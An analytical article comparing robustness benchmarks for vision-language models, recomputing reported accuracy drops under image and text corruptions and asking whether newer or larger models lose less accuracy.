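RRM is unreliable for models that score close to the guessing level. Kosmos-2 scored 34.6% on clean ScienceQA questions and 35.5% under corruption. Both scores are below the guessing level, so the formula divides one negative number by another and gives 27%, as if the model had lost most of its ability. *ChEF* marks this result as meaningless. The RRM printed for InstructBLIP on MMBench, 52.5%, is also wrong. Recalculating it from the model's accuracies gives 74.6%, which also fits the average printed in the same row.

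The relative size of a drop can depend heavily on the floor it is measured from, and guessing may be too low a floor. The nine main models in *VLM-RobustBench* score about 41% on MMBench without the pictures, compared with 27.6% from guessing. InstructBLIP fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, losing 25% of its margin over guessing. If it could also score 41% without the pictures, it would have lost about 40% of the accuracy the pictures added. Its no-image score is probably lower, since it is a much older model.

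*ChEF* stacks seven changes on one image: one type each of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption, then a crop, a resize and a rotation. These are meant to be mild, and the crop keeps at least 90% of the image. The changes to the text include typos, synonyms and a shifted or reversed order of the answer options. When tested separately, the text changes did more harm than the image changes, so InstructBLIP's loss of 9.7 points can't be attributed to image corruption alone.

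The effects of the text and the pictures can interact, so subtracting the effect of the text wouldn't isolate the effect of the pictures either. *SnapBench* (2026) tests whether models can find the right item from a photo and a written query. Corrupting the photo lowered the share of correct first results from 63.2% to 57.9%, and corrupting the text alone hardly changed it. Corrupting both lowered the share by 7.6 points more than the two separate losses combined. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) found the same kind of interaction in all four models it tested when it blurred the image and added misleading documents.

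### Average and worst case

The best-known figure from *VLM-RobustBench*, a drop of up to 34 points, is the largest of 133 results for one model. The preprint doesn't print a mean drop for its main models, but readers can recover it by multiplying Visual Gain (what the picture adds to accuracy) by the mean Relative Corruption Error (the share of that gain lost):

| MMBench | Qwen3-VL-30B | InternVL3.5-4B |
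|---|---|---|
| Visual Gain (points) | 47.7 | 44.9 |
| Mean Relative Corruption Error | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Mean drop (points) | 47.7 × 0.035 = 1.7 | 44.9 × 0.077 = 3.5 |
| Largest drop (points) | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| Settings that raised accuracy | 29% | 4% |

Across all nine models, the mean accuracy drop ranges from 1.7 to 3.5 points and the largest drop from 26 to 34 points. InternVL3.5-4B loses twice as much as Qwen3-VL-30B on average, but their largest drops are almost the same because one corruption, "upsample", causes the largest drop for every model.

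A few settings also account for much of the mean drop. The three strengths of "upsample" make up a fifth of Qwen3-VL-30B's total loss over the 133 settings, and adding the two stronger levels of elastic warping brings the share to a third. Without "upsample", which may crop the picture, the nine-model mean would fall only from 2.5 to 2.2 points, but each model's largest drop would fall to between 23 and 29 points.

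A worst case also tends to get worse as a suite adds settings, because any new setting may be more destructive than the existing ones. OCR-Robust takes its worst case over only 15 settings, so the result isn't comparable with the largest drop over 133 settings, even after converting both to relative drops.

### The suites on one scale

These are the figures that a reader is likely to take away from each suite, with what lies behind them:

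| Suite | Figure | Models and task | What it averages | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMCBench | 815 out of 2,900 | CogVLM, captions of hard images | 29 types, heavy only | none |
| Visual Robustness Benchmark | 9.2% relative drop | LLaVA-1.5 13B, VQAv2 | 14 types, levels 1–5 and clean | clean accuracy |
| R-Bench | 0.635 | GPT-4o, questions and captions | 33 types, three strengths | none |
| MLLM-IC | 4.9-point drop | 11 models, reduced question set | 40 types, levels 1–5 | clean accuracy |
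| Bench-C | 7.2-point drop | 13 models, selected questions | 19 types, levels 1–5 | clean accuracy |
| MMD-Bench | 7.3-point drop | BAGEL, six tests | 16 types, "hard" only | clean accuracy |
| VLM-RobustBench | 34-point drop | Molmo2-8B, MMBench | a single setting | clean accuracy |
| OCR-Robust | 91% retained | 18 systems, charts, tables and diagrams | 5 types, three levels | clean accuracy |
| ChEF | 73% retained | InstructBLIP, ScienceQA and MMBench | stacked image and text changes | clean accuracy above guessing |

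MMCBench and R-Bench published no clean scores, so nobody can calculate a drop from their main tables. Robust-U1 has clean R-Bench scores, but it poorly represents the models that Li and colleagues tested.

Most of the others can go on a common scale. This table uses mean accuracy on corrupted images throughout and leaves clean images out of the averages:

| Suite and models | Clean | Corrupted | Drop (points) | Relative drop | Rise in errors |
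|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RobustBench, nine models, MMBench | 88.2% | 85.6% | 2.5 | 3% | 21% |
| MLLM-IC, 11 models | 65.0% | 60.1% | 4.9 | 8% | 14% |
| OCR-Robust, GPT-5.2, documents and scenes | 74.7% | 68.0% | 6.7 | 9% | 26% |
| Bench-C, 13 models | 51.9% | 44.7% | 7.2 | 14% | 15% |
| MMD-Bench, BAGEL, "hard" | 66.9% | 59.6% | 7.3 | 11% | 22% |
| Visual Robustness Benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 13B | 79.8% | 71.1% | 8.7 | 11% | 43% |
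| OCR-Robust, GPT-5.2, charts, tables and diagrams | 71.8% | 62.9% | 8.9 | 12% | 32% |

The headline drop of 34 points is now the smallest in the table. The ranking still depends on which column is used. VLM-RobustBench shows about half the accuracy drop of MLLM-IC but a larger proportional rise in errors, because its models make so few errors on clean images.

The table puts the drops on one scale, but the tests behind them differ. Bench-C uses questions chosen because corruption changes the answers, which enlarges its drop. MMD-Bench's row covers only "hard", the strongest of its three levels. The corresponding level in VLM-RobustBench, "high", gives a mean drop of 4.6 points on MMBench. CLEAR-RL, BAGEL's successor, loses 7.5 points on MMBench at MMD-Bench's "hard" level, even though it was trained on those corruptions. The models differ, but this suggests that MMD-Bench's "hard" is harsher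 than VLM-RobustBench's "high".

### The same model on two suites

No two suites tested the same model on the same questions and corrupted images, so their accuracy drops can't be compared directly. The closest comparison is between the results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters in the Visual Robustness Benchmark and in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, the MLLM-IC paper. Averaged over five severity levels, the model's accuracy falls by 7.8 points in the first and 3.9 points in the second.

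That gap is about as large as the one within MLLM-IC between LLaVA-1.5, which loses 3.9 points, and GPT-4o, which loses 8.3. The reported drop can therefore depend as much on the test as on the model.

The choice of corruptions explains a third of the gap. If each type in the Visual Robustness Benchmark lowered accuracy as much as its family does in MLLM-IC (counting pixelation as compression and spatter as weather), LLaVA-1.5 would lose about 5.2 points instead of 3.9. The rest of the gap must come from the questions, the scoring and the severity of the corruptions. For example, MLLM-IC's multiple-choice format lets a model get some answers right by guessing.

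The harm from each family also differs:

| LLaVA-1.5, 7B: drop in points | Visual Robustness Benchmark | MLLM-IC |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 12.8 (defocus, zoom) | 8.5 |
| Weather | 11.2 (snow) | 2.7 |
| Noise | 11.1 | 6.4 |
| Shape change | 4.9 (elastic) | 4.4 |
| Colour | 4.5 (brightness, contrast, saturation) | 1.7 |
| Compression | 1.6 (JPEG) | 7.4 |

Compression is nearly the most harmful corruption family for LLaVA-1.5 on MLLM-IC but the mildest on the other suite. Either the compression settings in MLLM-IC are much stronger, or its questions depend more on the detail that compression removes. Either paper alone would be misleading about how LLaVA-1.5 handles JPEG files in general.

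Reported drops can differ even when studies use the same question set and severity scale. In the latent denoising study by Parikh and colleagues, another LLaVA-1.5 model lost 7.3 points on VQAv2 under level 5 noise. In the Visual Robustness Benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 11.1 points under noise averaged over all five levels, which should be milder. Parikh and colleagues trained their own copy of the model, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a smaller loss at the highest level. The noise settings, or the way the two groups applied them, probably differ.

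Newer models show the same dependence on the test:

| Drop in points | MMBench, VLM-RobustBench | Documents and scenes, OCR-Robust | Charts, tables and diagrams, OCR-Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 3.0 | 3.1 | 8.5 |
| InternVL3.5, 14B | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The two models are nearly equal in the first two columns, but Qwen loses much more in the third. GPT-4o's drops look more consistent, at 8.3 points on MLLM-IC and 7.6 on Bench-C. The Bench-C figure comes from only 100 questions selected for instability, so the similarity may well be a coincidence.

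### Do newer models lose less?

Comparing models within a suite avoids most of these problems. In the pairs below, the second model is the newer one:

| Test | Models | Drops (points) | Relative drops | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Robustness Benchmark | ViLT, LLaVA-1.5 13B | 6.7, 8.7 | 9%, 11% | 64.6%, 71.1% |
| MLLM-IC | LLaVA-1.5 7B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 3.9, 6.8 | 6%, 9% | 62.7%, 71.9% |
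| Latent denoising test, level 5 | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 6.1, 19.9 | 12%, 26% | 46.4%, 56.0% |
| OCR-Robust, documents and scenes | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 0.9, 6.7 | 1%, 9% | 59.7%, 68.0% |
| OCR-Robust, charts, tables and diagrams | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 3.4, 8.9 | 7%, 12% | 46.3%, 62.9% |

In every pair, the newer model's accuracy drops more, in both absolute and relative terms, but it still answers more questions correctly on the corrupted images. This makes sense if the newer model's extra correct answers depend on fine detail. If a model can't read a small label in the clean image, blurring the label won't lower its accuracy.

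The pattern has exceptions. GPT-4o scores slightly below the older LLaVA-1.5 on corrupted MLLM-IC images, and the 2023 model mPLUG-Owl2 loses slightly more there than Qwen2.5-VL or Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *SnapBench*, the older type of retrieval model, which uses separate networks for images and text, loses more than the type built on a multimodal language model.

If newer models lose more accuracy because they start higher, clean accuracy should predict the drop. In MLLM-IC, the correlation between the two is about 0.8 across all 11 models, but about 0.4 without MiniGPT-4 and Otter, which score far below the rest and have little accuracy to lose.

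In *VLM-RobustBench*, the correlation between clean accuracy and mean drop across the same nine models is about −0.5 on MMBench and +0.5 on MMMU-Pro. With nine models, either correlation could be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues also conclude that higher clean accuracy doesn't necessarily bring greater robustness.

Model size is no better a guide. These are the mean drops in *VLM-RobustBench*, from the smallest model in each family to the largest:

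| Family and sizes | MMBench (points) | MMMU-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL: 4B, 8B, 30B | 1.9, 2.5, 1.7 | −0.5, 0.5, 2.1 |
| InternVL3.5: 4B, 8B, 14B | 3.5, 3.3, 2.7 | 1.4, 2.3, 0.8 |
| Molmo2: 4B, 8B | 2.4, 2.1 | 0.6, 0.1 |

The largest model in each family loses the least accuracy on MMBench, but by less than a point. On MMMU-Pro, the largest Qwen3-VL loses the most in its family, perhaps because the images raise its accuracy more there (by 17 points, against 7 for the smallest). In the Visual Robustness Benchmark, the larger LLaVA-1.5 loses about a point more than the smaller one.

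*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* compares models that differ more in size, using mild blur. It tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and SmolVLM2-500M on 100 questions that both had answered correctly on clean images, and each model's accuracy fell by 3 points. The larger model ran in a compressed 4-bit form, which the paper reports added 3 points to its loss. Size may therefore help within the Qwen family, but each point represents only one question.

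None of this evidence covers the latest models. The ICML version of *VLM-RobustBench* includes GPT-5.4-mini, and *BRUCE*, an August 2026 test of scientific questions under increasing corruption, includes Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. *The Illusion of Grounding*, from November 2026, still used InternVL3, Qwen2-VL and two LLaVA models. As of December 5, 2026, there appear to be no published corruption results for models released in the second half of the year, so it is unknown whether the newest models lose less accuracy.
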